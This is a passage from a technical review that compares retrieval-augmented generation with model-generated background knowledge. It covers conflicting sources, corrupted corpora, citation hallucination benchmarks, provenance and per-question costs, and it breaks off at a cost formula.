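Web searches often return conflicting answers. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous and ran each through Google. A person then read up to ten results per question and recorded the answer each result supported on its own. For 25% of the questions, the results supported at least two different answers. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

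The 25% probably overstates how often sources directly contradict each other. The definition counts any difference between answers, including a mistaken reading of a neighbouring fact, and the annotators saw only Google's short extracts. One person judged each question. When a researcher repeated 50 of the judgements, the two sets agreed moderately well on whether there was a conflict (0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

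Models did worse on questions where web sources conflicted. GPT-4o mini scored 42.5% exact match on these questions and 54.1% on the others, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 35.8% and 53.1%. Part of this gap may exist because the questions with conflicting sources are also harder. Keeping only results from trusted sites brought no improvement. Telling the models to go with the majority raised Claude's score on the questions with conflicting sources by two points and lowered GPT-4o mini's by two.

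Generated passages conflict with each other less than retrieved ones, but repeated samples can share a mistake, as InstructGPT's passages about the Jordan River did. Their agreement then makes the mistake look like a fact. Disagreement between retrieved passages is a sign that something is wrong, and the system can tell the user about it.

### Stale and damaged collections

A collection can also contain a wrong answer with nothing to contradict it. Documents go out of date, people mistype figures and scanning software misreads text. A system that still searched DPR's 2018 copy of Wikipedia could name Theresa May as the current British prime minister.

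Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured the harm from such errors. They took 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and turned each into a short reference article that states the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, then wrote damaged versions of every article, at three levels of severity for each of these four kinds of damage:

- **False answer:** the article names a wrong option as the correct one.
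- **Contradiction:** the article keeps the right answer but adds a statement that another option is correct.
- **Wrong number:** a figure in the answer gains, loses or swaps a digit, while the letter of the correct option stays the same.
- **Off-topic text:** the article ends with two or three irrelevant sentences.

Five models then answered 700 of the questions with up to five articles in the prompt. In the "mixed" condition, search could return any version of an article, and about 79% of the articles it returned were damaged. Each of the other conditions limited search to one kind of article. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over severity levels.

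| Articles in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Undamaged | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Mixed | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Off-topic text | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong number | 96.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
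| Contradiction | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| False answer | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

All five models did worse with articles containing false answers than with no articles, and Llama scored about as well as random guessing among four options. Off-topic text lowered scores by less than five points. The mixed collection did much less harm than false answers alone, probably because off-topic text and wrong numbers leave the correct option in place, so the right answer still appeared often.

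A model's own knowledge did not predict whether it would resist a false article. Qwen3-32B answered more questions from memory than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but with false articles it got 29.9% right and Opus got 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with moderate contradictions (41.1%) than with subtle or obvious ones (about 56% each). However, Claude 3 Haiku set these levels, and no person checked that the moderate contradictions read as moderate.

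The experiment exaggerates both the help and the harm that retrieval can do. Each undamaged article practically gives the answer to one test question, which is why every model scored at least 98.6% with them. In the false-answer condition, search could not find a correct version of the article, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the articles might be wrong. In real use, incorrect documents more often appear alongside correct ones. Two of the models come from the same family as the model that wrote the damaged articles, which may have affected how they read those articles. The order of the rows is better evidence than the exact percentages.

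Telling a model to be careful may not keep false passages from misleading it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* also tested passages in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and prompting small models to decline did not solve the problem. False generated background probably misleads a model in the same way, since it is also fluent and on topic.

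### Errors made with the right passage in the prompt

In Do and colleagues' test, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 15.5% of questions even when it had every document it needed. The other seven models did so for 16.6% to 26.3% of questions.

These figures apparently include questions with a false premise, such as one asking which rock formation in Peru contains the fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. The model should point out the mistake in such questions. GPT-5 did so for 24% of them without retrieval and 50.5% with it, while GPT-4.1 did so for 1% without retrieval and 2.8% with it. The error rates on ordinary questions are therefore probably lower.

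A model can also add things that its passages don't contain. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, analysed 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every stretch of text that contradicted the retrieved passages or had no support in them. The share of answers with at least one such stretch ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. In one case, Llama 2 mentioned a SIM card that wasn't in any of the passages. Some of the marked text may be true, so these figures are not rates of false answers. The models are from 2023, and current ones would almost certainly do better.

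A system can also be too cautious, declining to answer even when the answer is in the text it retrieved. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures. In some of these cases the product answered wrongly, and in others it declined to answer.

Retrieval doesn't cause much more of this error than generated background does. On Natural Questions, Yu and colleagues' trained reader made it about as often with retrieved passages as with generated ones.

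### Looking up a record instead of a passage

A structured database returns a record of a specific fact, such as the chromosome a gene is on, so the reader doesn't have to find it in a paragraph. A query for an exact name that isn't in the database returns nothing, whereas dense search always returns the nearest passages. The hard part becomes writing the query, since a vague one can return the record for something else.

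The most thorough tests of retrieval have been in genomics, where many facts exist only as database entries. *GeneGPT* (2023) had OpenAI's Codex model write requests to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. On GeneTuring, a set of genomics questions, the system averaged 0.83 out of 1. The version of Bing that answered from web pages averaged 0.44, and ChatGPT without retrieval averaged 0.12. These systems used different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the database.

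Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, came closer to a controlled test by running GPT-4o alone, with web access and with NCBI requests. When asked to convert a gene's identifier in the Ensembl database into its usual symbol, GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time from memory, but web access brought its accuracy to 99%. Web access made little difference when the task was to locate single-letter variants in DNA, probably because few web pages mention rare variants, but with NCBI requests GPT-4o located every one correctly.

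The database version was not better on every task, and it scored zero on the gene symbols that GPT-4o had easily found on the web (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026, *GeneGenie*). Text search suits facts repeated on many pages, while databases are better for facts that appear only as entries.

Abdelsalam and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four more recent models from Anthropic and Google on all 1,600 GeneTuring questions. When the models answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 15.8% exact match. With the researchers' system, which searches curated gene and protein records, queries NCBI and runs analysis programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 72.4%. Part of the gap comes from format, because exact match rejects correct answers in the wrong form and only the system had detailed instructions on how to write each kind of answer. But two language models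 that graded meaning as well as wording also scored the system's answers higher, by more than four points out of ten on average.

Performance varied widely between tasks. All six models got over 99% right when translating DNA into protein, but a program computes that answer without looking anything up. The median for identifying protein-coding genes was 8%. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous entries in the NCBI database, where a gene can have both coding and non-coding forms, and to prompts that didn't address such cases.

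Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, classified the errors that lookups add. They rebuilt GeneGPT with GPT-4o mini, because OpenAI had retired the original models, and read its mistakes. In some cases NCBI had no record of the answer. In others the model wrote a request in the wrong format and the system got stuck in a loop, or a very long response made the model lose track of the question. Their own system, GenomAgent, queries several databases at once and writes short programs to extract the relevant field from long responses. It averaged 0.93 on nine GeneTuring tasks, against 0.83 for the best version of GeneGPT, but they did not test which changes produced the gain.

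## Can a reader check where a statement came from?

When a system looks a fact up, it can record which document or database entry the fact came from, which is called the fact's provenance. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many days of unused leave carry over to next year, and it answers "five". If the answer came from a retrieved document, the employee can open the document, read the whole rule and see that the personnel department wrote it in 2023. If the rule has changed since, someone can correct the document, and the system will use the new rule the next time it retrieves the passage. If the model answered from memory, the employee has no document to open or correct, and no date or author to judge the answer by.

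A reader can trace a retrieved passage to its source because the index can store a title, date and address with it. The system has no such details to attach to a generated passage, because training fits one shared set of weights to all the documents and keeps no record of which document a fact came from.

Even with retrieval, the source of the passages is more certain than the source of the answer. The system can identify which passages it put in the prompt, but the model writes the answer, and wrong answers can also cite sources, as they did in the CustomGPT.ai study. A reader who wants to rely on a citation therefore has to check that the source exists and that it supports the statement.

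### Sources that a model names from memory

A user can ask a model to cite sources in a passage it writes from memory. The citations appear to show where the statements came from, but the model generates the author, title and year in the same way as the rest of the text. It can get them wrong in the same way, as three models did with the title of Kalai's dissertation.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023, and the resulting brief relied on court decisions that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. Asking again did not verify the cases, because the second answer came from the same model weights as the first. A search in one of those databases would have quickly shown that the cases did not exist. The judge fined two lawyers and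 their firm $5,000.

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and used eight invented quotations. The tracker counts only inventions that somebody noticed, and part of the rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

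An invented court case is fairly easy to catch, but an invented quotation from a real case is harder because the reader has to open the decision and look for the words.

### How HalluHard checks citations

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure. They had models answer difficult questions with citations, then used a program to look up the cited sources and compare them with the claims. They ran some models with and without web search. Without search, the models answered directly and did not write a separate background passage first. But their answers were long, cited texts written from memory, so they are a better guide to generated background than the one-word answers in most tests.

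The benchmark has 950 opening questions:

- **Law (250 questions):** most come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote another 50 based on past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- **Research (250):** a model wrote these from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
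- **Medicine (250):** a model wrote these from clinical guidelines published before 2023.
- **Coding (200):** these ask for help in Python, Scala, R or Elixir.

The papers and guidelines were probably in the models' training data, given the cut-off dates. After a model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

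For law, research and medicine, the judging program splits each answer into single claims, each with its cited source. It searches the web up to five times per claim and can open up to two web pages and one PDF each time. It then picks out the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words, and gives two verdicts. One is whether the source exists and matches the citation. The other is whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated:

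hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that the program could check

In one failed claim, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its short factual questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time, which a reader couldn't learn from the reference alone.

The rate measures whether the cited source supports a statement, so a true statement with the wrong source counts as hallucinated and a false statement that its source contains does not. The program checks only cited claims, so an uncited claim can't count against a model.

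Programmers rarely cite sources, so for coding the program checks the whole answer for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, such as `dataframe` in `from numpy import dataframe`. A single invented item marks the whole answer as hallucinated. The benchmark's average score therefore combines a share of claims in the other three fields with a share of answers in coding.

To test the judging program, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours reading the papers behind about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the verdicts about whether the source was right and 92.5% of those about whether it supported the claim. The program matched their joint verdicts 97.0% and 87.9% of the time, respectively. If these few answers are typical, it gets roughly one in eight of the verdicts on support wrong. Using provenance properly is slow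 because, although a reader can open a source quickly, deciding whether a technical paper supports a sentence takes minutes.

### What search changed

Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each of law, research and medicine, and up to five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 coding conversations. These are the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both ways, with GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode:

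| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. The rate fell most in research and medicine, where a claim usually depends on the details of one document.

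Search did not help GPT-5.2 in law, where its rate rose by two points, or Opus in coding, where its rate rose by three. Both rises are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's rate in law without search ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how much the model reasoned before answering, and it didn't fall steadily with more reasoning. Still, search made no measurable difference in these two cases, though it cut Opus's rate by over 50 points in research and medicine. One possible reason in law is that bar-exam questions test settled rules, which are explained many times in training data, so search had less to add. Without search, GPT-5.2 also made far more unsupported claims about research and medicine than about law.

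Without search, rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, a very small model. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5. These models are all at least a generation old, and current ones would probably have lower rates. Gemini 3 Pro appears only without search, because the program could not open the links that Google's search service returned. A reader who could not open the links would likewise be unable to trace a statement to its source.

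These rates are far higher than those on other tests. With thinking and web search, GPT-5 gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, about 1% of the claims from GPT-5 family models are hallucinated, even without search. Part of the difference is that HalluHard's questions are deliberately obscure. Its standard is also stricter, because the cited source itself must support the claim, whereas on LongFact a claim usually counts as correct if any search result supports it. A model writing background from memory can therefore meet the LongFact standard but fail the HalluHard one by stating something true and citing the wrong source.

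### Real sources that do not support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately. The first three columns of percentages below are their figures. The last column shows claims whose source is real and correctly cited but doesn't support them, calculated by subtracting the claims with a wrong source from all the hallucinated claims.

| Model | Web search | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported by source | Hallucinated (either failure) | Real source, unsupported claim |
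|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search nearly eliminated invented and garbled references for both models. For Opus, it also halved the share of claims citing a real source that doesn't support them. For GPT-5.2, that share only fell from 47.2% to 46.2%. With search on, 49% of GPT-5.2's claims with a sound reference were unsupported, compared with 24% for Opus. On these questions, a reader who confirms that GPT-5.2 cited a real paper on the right subject still knows very little about whether the paper supports the claim.

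The models differ partly because Claude cites many more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often cites research papers. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned, so a model may have seen only an abstract or a search extract and filled in the rest. GPT-5.2's higher rate could therefore be partly a result of citing primary sources. The judging program may also have missed some support, since it reads only selected parts of a long paper.

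Without search, over 60% of Opus's claims and over 70% of GPT-5.2's cited a source that existed as described, which is better than the *Mata* case might suggest. Fan and colleagues think this is because paper titles appear all over the web, in reference lists and abstracts, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. If they are right, a model can often give a real paper's title and rough subject but fabricates the details. The references can then make a generated passage more misleading, because they pass a quick check even when the details attributed to them are made up.

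The number of citations is a poor measure of their quality. When Opus reasoned more before answering the legal questions, it cited 1,073 different sources instead of 734, but its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers, and hallucination rates on the legal questions rose as the conversation went on. Each model processes the whole conversation before it answers, so its earlier mistakes become part of its background. Generate-then-read has the same weakness, because the reader model receives any false reference in the passage and cannot detect the error.

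Products marketed for their citations have had this problem too. In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues, whose questions make up most of HalluHard's legal set, tested the AI research tools of the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search legal databases and link to what they find. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without such a database. The models in these products have changed since, but the results show why a lawyer couldn't rely on an answer just because it linked to a real case.

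### Obscure papers are riskier than invented ones

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models make things up because they can't tell real sources from fictitious ones. They wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups asked about real artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries and real research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and papers. The other three asked for very obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

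The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. When it was real but obscure, they tended to give a wrong answer instead. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real paper leaves a faint one. The model then has some chance of guessing correctly, and Kalai and colleagues argue that its training has rewarded guessing.

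This result makes generated background harder to check than if models mostly made up sources, which a search for the title would catch. That search won't reveal a false statement about a real, obscure paper, and few readers know such a paper well enough to notice the mistake. Turning on thinking helped GPT-5.2, which then declined considerably more often, especially on the little-known items, but DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. The models also declined much more often on the short questions than in the long, cited answers, so a model that declines when asked for one fact may not do so in the middle of a paragraph.

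### Tracing text back to training data

Another approach is to search the model's training data for the text behind a statement. This requires the data to be public, which rules out most leading models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which searches that data within seconds. The tool finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

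A match proves that the wording exists in the training data, but not that the model learned the statement from the matching document. The same words may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model may have put together a common phrase by itself. If the model has paraphrased its source, the tool will find nothing. A match is also not evidence that the statement is true, and the institute warns against treating the documents as citations. The tool is most useful for spotting text that a model has copied, or for finding where an odd claim might have started.

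Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, search by meaning and do it before the model answers. They used Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and indexed the 207 billion tokens of text it was trained on. Their system, RETAIN, works in three steps:

1. A retriever finds the ten training passages whose meaning is closest to the question.
2. A classifier, which is Pythia with extra training, goes through the passages and decides whether each one contains enough to answer the question. If none does, the system replies "I don't know".
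3. Another specially trained copy of Pythia answers from the first passage that the classifier accepted.

They tested it on TriviaQA questions, sorted by whether the answer was in Pythia's training data. To sort them, they searched for documents containing both the accepted answer and the key names in the question, and had a language model judge up to 100 documents per question. If none qualified, they checked the ten passages closest in meaning. The test set had 10,672 questions whose answers were in the training data and 594 whose answers were not. People who repeated some of the judgements agreed with the language model 82.8% of the time, so some questions are probably in the wrong group.

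Their main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's answers that exactly match an accepted one, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. F1 is the average that punishes a low value in either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pythia, told to decline if it doesn't know | 30.8 |
| The best method that trains Pythia to decline, without documents | 40.1 |
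| Pythia with retrieved training passages, no extra training | 40.0 |
| The same, plus the classifier | 46.6 |
| The full system | 58.6 |

Giving Pythia passages from its training data raised its score by nine points. Like the work of Calderon and colleagues, this suggests that models fail to recall much of the text they were trained on. An earlier method labelled a question unanswerable if a model could not answer it reliably. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions that this method would label unanswerable.

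Pythia gave its answers almost the same probabilities whether or not its training data contained the answer to the question. A model like Pythia therefore can't use its confidence to flag the sentences in generated background that nothing in its training data supports. A larger model may do better.

The full system is still far from reliable, with a precision of 62.8% and a recall of 54.9%. These figures imply that it attempted about 9,300 of the 11,266 questions and got about 3,500 of those wrong by exact match. It also declined at least 1,350 questions that it could have answered from its training data. It did better at recognising unanswerable questions, declining 87.6% of a separate set of 930.

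Kusuma and colleagues then replaced the retriever with one that supplied a suitable document whenever one existed. The system scored 60.6 with the documents that came with TriviaQA and 68.3 with documents from Pythia's training data. They take this to mean that a model makes better use of text it has seen before than of outside text. A simpler possible explanation is that the training documents had passed a check that they contained the answer, and the system had learned to answer from such passages, while the TriviaQA documents might be longer or less direct.

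With RETAIN, a reader can check the passage that the model answered from, because it is in the prompt. This makes the method a form of RAG, with the training data as its corpus. The passage shows where the answer came from, but not how the model would have produced the fact without it. Being in the training data also doesn't make a passage accurate, since that data includes errors, outdated pages and forum posts along with reference works. The amount of training data is another obstacle. Preparing Pythia's training data for search by meaning took 240 hours on three GPUs, and recent models have trained on many times more text.

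## What does each approach cost to build and run?

Retrieval has an upfront cost because the documents must be made searchable before the system can answer any questions. Generating background knowledge avoids this cost, but the model has to write a new passage for every question.

### The cost formulas

Providers charge by the token, with one price for input (the text a model reads) and a higher one for output (the text it writes). Let p_in and p_out be those prices, q the number of tokens in the question and instructions, and a the number in the answer. Direct answering then costs

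p_in · q + p_out · a

In generate-then-read, the model writes a passage of g tokens and then answers with that passage in its prompt:

[p_in · q + p_out · g] + [p_in · (q + g) + p_out · a]

The first bracket pays for writing the passage and the second for answering from it. In retrieval, the system puts r tokens of retrieved text in the prompt:

F/Q + s + p_in · (q + r) + p_out · a

F is the cost of building, storing and refreshing the index over some period, Q is the number of questions in that period, and s is the fee for each search. *M-RAG* (2026) also treats indexing as a one-off cost spread over all the queries that use the index.

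OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, and Anthropic's, *Pricing*, show output costing five times as much as input for the companies' main models. Google has the same ratio for one of its Gemini models, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Writing a 300-token passage therefore costs as much as reading 1,500 tokens, and the model then has to read the passage too, so for the same money it could read 1,800 tokens of retrieved text.

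### A worked example at current prices

The table compares one generated passage of 300 tokens with five retrieved passages of 100 words each, the length DPR used. A hundred English words make about 130 tokens, so the five passages total about 650. The table shows how much each option adds to the cost of 1,000 questions with three OpenAI models, whose input and output prices per million tokens are in the column headings. It leaves out the question, instructions and answer, which cost nearly the same either way.

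| Background | GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) | GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 / $10) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 / $0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated passage | $14.40 | $3.60 | $0.18 |
| Five passages from the system's own index | $5.20 | $1.30 | $0.07 |
| Five passages from OpenAI's file search | $7.70 | $3.80 | $2.57 |
| Five passages from a paid web search | $15.20 | $11.30 | $10.07 |

With GPT-6.2 Astra, writing the 300-token passage at $40 per million tokens and reading it at $8 per million costs 1.44 cents per question. The last two rows add OpenAI's fees of $2.50 per 1,000 file searches and $10 per 1,000 web searches. Anthropic charges the same three pairs of token prices for Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches after the first 5,000 each month, which are free.

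Passages from an existing index cost about a third as much as a generated passage, whichever model reads them. A paid web search costs about the same as a generated passage with Astra, but with Luna the search fee alone is over 50 times the cost of generating a passage.

Retrieval usually costs more than in this example because most systems send more text. The passages in *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) were about 515 tokens each, including the question and labels such as the section title. Ten of those would cost about $41 per 1,000 questions with Astra. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens, so reading one in full would cost $20 per 1,000 questions with Claude Fable 5.2, more than the generated passage costs.

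Generation can have extra costs too. Yu and colleagues got their best results from ten passages per question, which would cost $144 per 1,000 questions with Astra, not counting the worked examples in their prompts. Providers also charge for thinking tokens at the output price, so using 1,000 of them before each passage would add another $400 per 1,000 questions.

A small collection may not need a search system, because the whole collection can go in every prompt. Providers charge much less for text at the start of a prompt if they have processed it recently, a feature called prompt caching. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol instead of $2. Putting a 100,000-token staff handbook in every prompt would add one cent to the cost of each question, plus 50 cents for each 12 hours that the handbook stays in the cache. The drawback is that most models invent more answers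 as the prompt gets longer.

### Building and storing the index

Dense search stores one list of numbers per passage. For the copy of Wikipedia that DPR searched, the size is

21,015,324 passages × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 65 GB

A developer can buy such lists cheaply from a provider. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* costs $0.02 per million tokens, and a larger version costs $0.13. At 130 tokens per passage, Wikipedia comes to about 2.7 billion tokens, so the one-off bill would be about $55 with the small model or $355 with the large one. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the two models return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per passage by default, which would double or quadruple the size of the index, but a developer can ask for shorter lists.

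Storage soon costs more than the embeddings did. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for file search, with one gigabyte free, so 65 GB would cost nearly $2,200 a year. Developers can instead rent machines. The small system in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) used one at $0.09 an hour for its database and another at $0.05 for the rest of the application, or about $1,200 a year in total. A 65 GB index would need a bigger machine unless the developer compressed it, which makes the search less exact. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a compressed index for 20 billion tokens of text, seven times as much as Wikipedia, took only about 4 GB, though the text itself could take up to 80 GB.

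These fixed costs matter less as traffic grows. If a company spends $2,200 a year on its index and employees ask 10,000 questions, the index costs 22 cents per question, far more than the tokens cost. With ten million questions, it costs about a fiftieth of a cent per question.

The index also needs refreshing. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) assumed weekly re-embedding of a company's documents, and found that this interval affected the cost per question less than the choice of model or the number of questions per hour. Rebuilding the Wikipedia index weekly with OpenAI's small model would cost about $2,800 a year. Re-embedding only the pages that had changed would cost much less, but switching to a different embedding model requires re-embedding every page.

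Some systems have a language model read the entire collection to extract facts and the links between them, which is much more expensive than embedding the text. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) compared published costs for indexing a small collection of 11,656 Wikipedia passages, totaling 5.64 MB. KET-RAG cost $1.89 and PropRAG about $4. Microsoft's GraphRAG cost $2.30 in a cheap configuration and $24.94 in a more capable one. Embedding the same text with OpenAI's small model would cost about three cents.

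Sanchez and Dehnad scaled the two GraphRAG figures up to a terabyte of documents and got $428,000 and $4.6 million. They assumed that cost grows in proportion to size, which nobody seems to have tested at that scale. They estimate that answering 10,000 questions a day for a year would cost at most 1/350 as much as building the graph. The developers' own papers on three of the five systems in the audit give no dollar cost for indexing.

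### What commercial products cost per question

Do Rosario and colleagues recorded the time and cost of every request in their test of three RAG products and GPT-5.4 answering directly.

| System | Median time | 90% of answers arrived within | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answering | 3.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds | $0.0006 |
| Google File Search | 12.4 seconds | 14.8 seconds | $0.0018 |
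| OpenAI file search (GPT-5.4) | 9.2 seconds | 12.7 seconds | $0.047 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 7.0 seconds | 19.1 seconds | $0.100 |

The cheapest system wrote no background passage, so its $0.0006 per question covers only a short question and an answer of a few words. With generate-then-read, a 300-token passage would add about half a cent at GPT-5.4's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The total would be about $0.006 per question, which is ten times the cost of direct answering, three times the cost of Google's product and an eighth of the cost of OpenAI's.

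Retrieval itself explains little of the wide range in cost among the three products. CustomGPT.ai charges a flat fee. Google's product used a small model whose tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.4's. OpenAI's $0.047 would pay for roughly 18,000 input tokens, so its product probably sent far more text with each question than the 650 tokens in the worked example.

A correct answer cost 0.19 cents from Google's product and 0.21 cents from GPT-5.4 without documents, calculated as each system's cost per question divided by its share of correct answers. The lower price of Google's model accounts for much of the difference.

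The search step alone probably doesn't account for most of a user's wait, although Do Rosario and colleagues conclude from the times that retrieval does. In one of the systems in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, a model rewrote each query before searching. Searching took 0–5% of the total time and re-sorting the results took 0–2%, while rewriting the query and writing the answer took nearly half each. The extra seconds in commercial products may therefore come mostly from additional model calls and long prompts. But search can be slow when the index is complex. *M-RAG* reports several seconds per query for LightRAG, a system that searches a graph, and under 0.2 seconds for its own simpler index. Do Rosario and colleagues did not time generate-then-read, but it also needs a second model call, so it would take longer than the 3.0 seconds of direct answering.

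Re-sorting can also be expensive if a large model does it. The small re-sorting model in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* added almost nothing to the cost. But Abdallah and colleagues used large language models, spent over 1,500 (presumably dollars) on tests with two question sets, and skipped the third because of the cost.

### Documents, licences and testing

A company has to turn its documents into clean text before it can index them. Sturm and colleagues, at BMW and universities in Munich, worked with two BMW collections, car manuals and vehicle fault tickets. The manuals were PDF files, so the researchers had GPT-4o convert them to text, including descriptions of the pictures and icons, and then split them into 2,168 sections. Staff had written the 3,456 tickets in a hurry, with many abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. GPT-4o classified 16% of the words in the tickets as unusual,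 compared with 1% in the manuals.

Some of this material was confidential, so Sturm and colleagues could not release it. A search system for confidential files also has to check what each employee may read. Otherwise it can put a restricted document in the prompt, and the model can repeat it to someone who may not read it. Generated background avoids this problem as long as the model was not trained on the files.

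Licences apply to the search software as well as the documents, and they are easy to overlook. Sanchez and Dehnad examined four leading systems for answering questions that draw on several documents. Three of the systems got their best results with NV-Embed-v2, an NVIDIA embedding model whose licence forbids commercial use, and none of the papers describing those three mentions the restriction. An NVIDIA employee attributed the restriction to non-commercial data in the model's training.

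Until mid-2026, a company that obeyed NV-Embed-v2's licence had to accept slightly worse search. Sanchez and Dehnad tested thirteen embedding models on the same 1,000 questions, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 2.3 percentage points fewer of the needed passages in its top five results than NV-Embed-v2 did. In July 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which matched NV-Embed-v2 to within the margin of error and which companies may use commercially and run on their own machines. A company that runs its own model pays for the hardware but pays no fee per token when it rebuilds the index.

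Testing takes money and skilled time. The test by Do Rosario and colleagues cost just under $900 in fees, excluding staff time, for about 16,000 calls to the products and 33,000 votes by the grading models. Trial runs exposed five faults in the testing software, one of which would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

Public test questions are little use for private documents, so Sturm and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from the BMW files and rate each one from zero to four, then kept only those rated four. Small settings also matter. Sanchez and Dehnad found that the question format for one embedding model changed the share of needed passages it found by up to 11.6 points. Generate-then-read avoids the work on documents but still needs testing, because its accuracy depends on the model and the prompt.

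### Checking by hand

The time a person spends checking generated background is a large cost that no price list includes. The two students who checked citations for HalluHard took about five minutes per claim, and each claim came with a source. Suppose a 300-token passage makes ten claims and a checker earns $30 an hour. At that rate, checking the passage would cost $25, while writing it with GPT-6.2 Astra costs just over a cent. Without sources, the checker would also have to find evidence for each claim. Answers based on retrieved passages need checking too, but the checker already has the evidence.

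Sturm and colleagues put human work into a formula for the expected cost of getting one acceptable answer:

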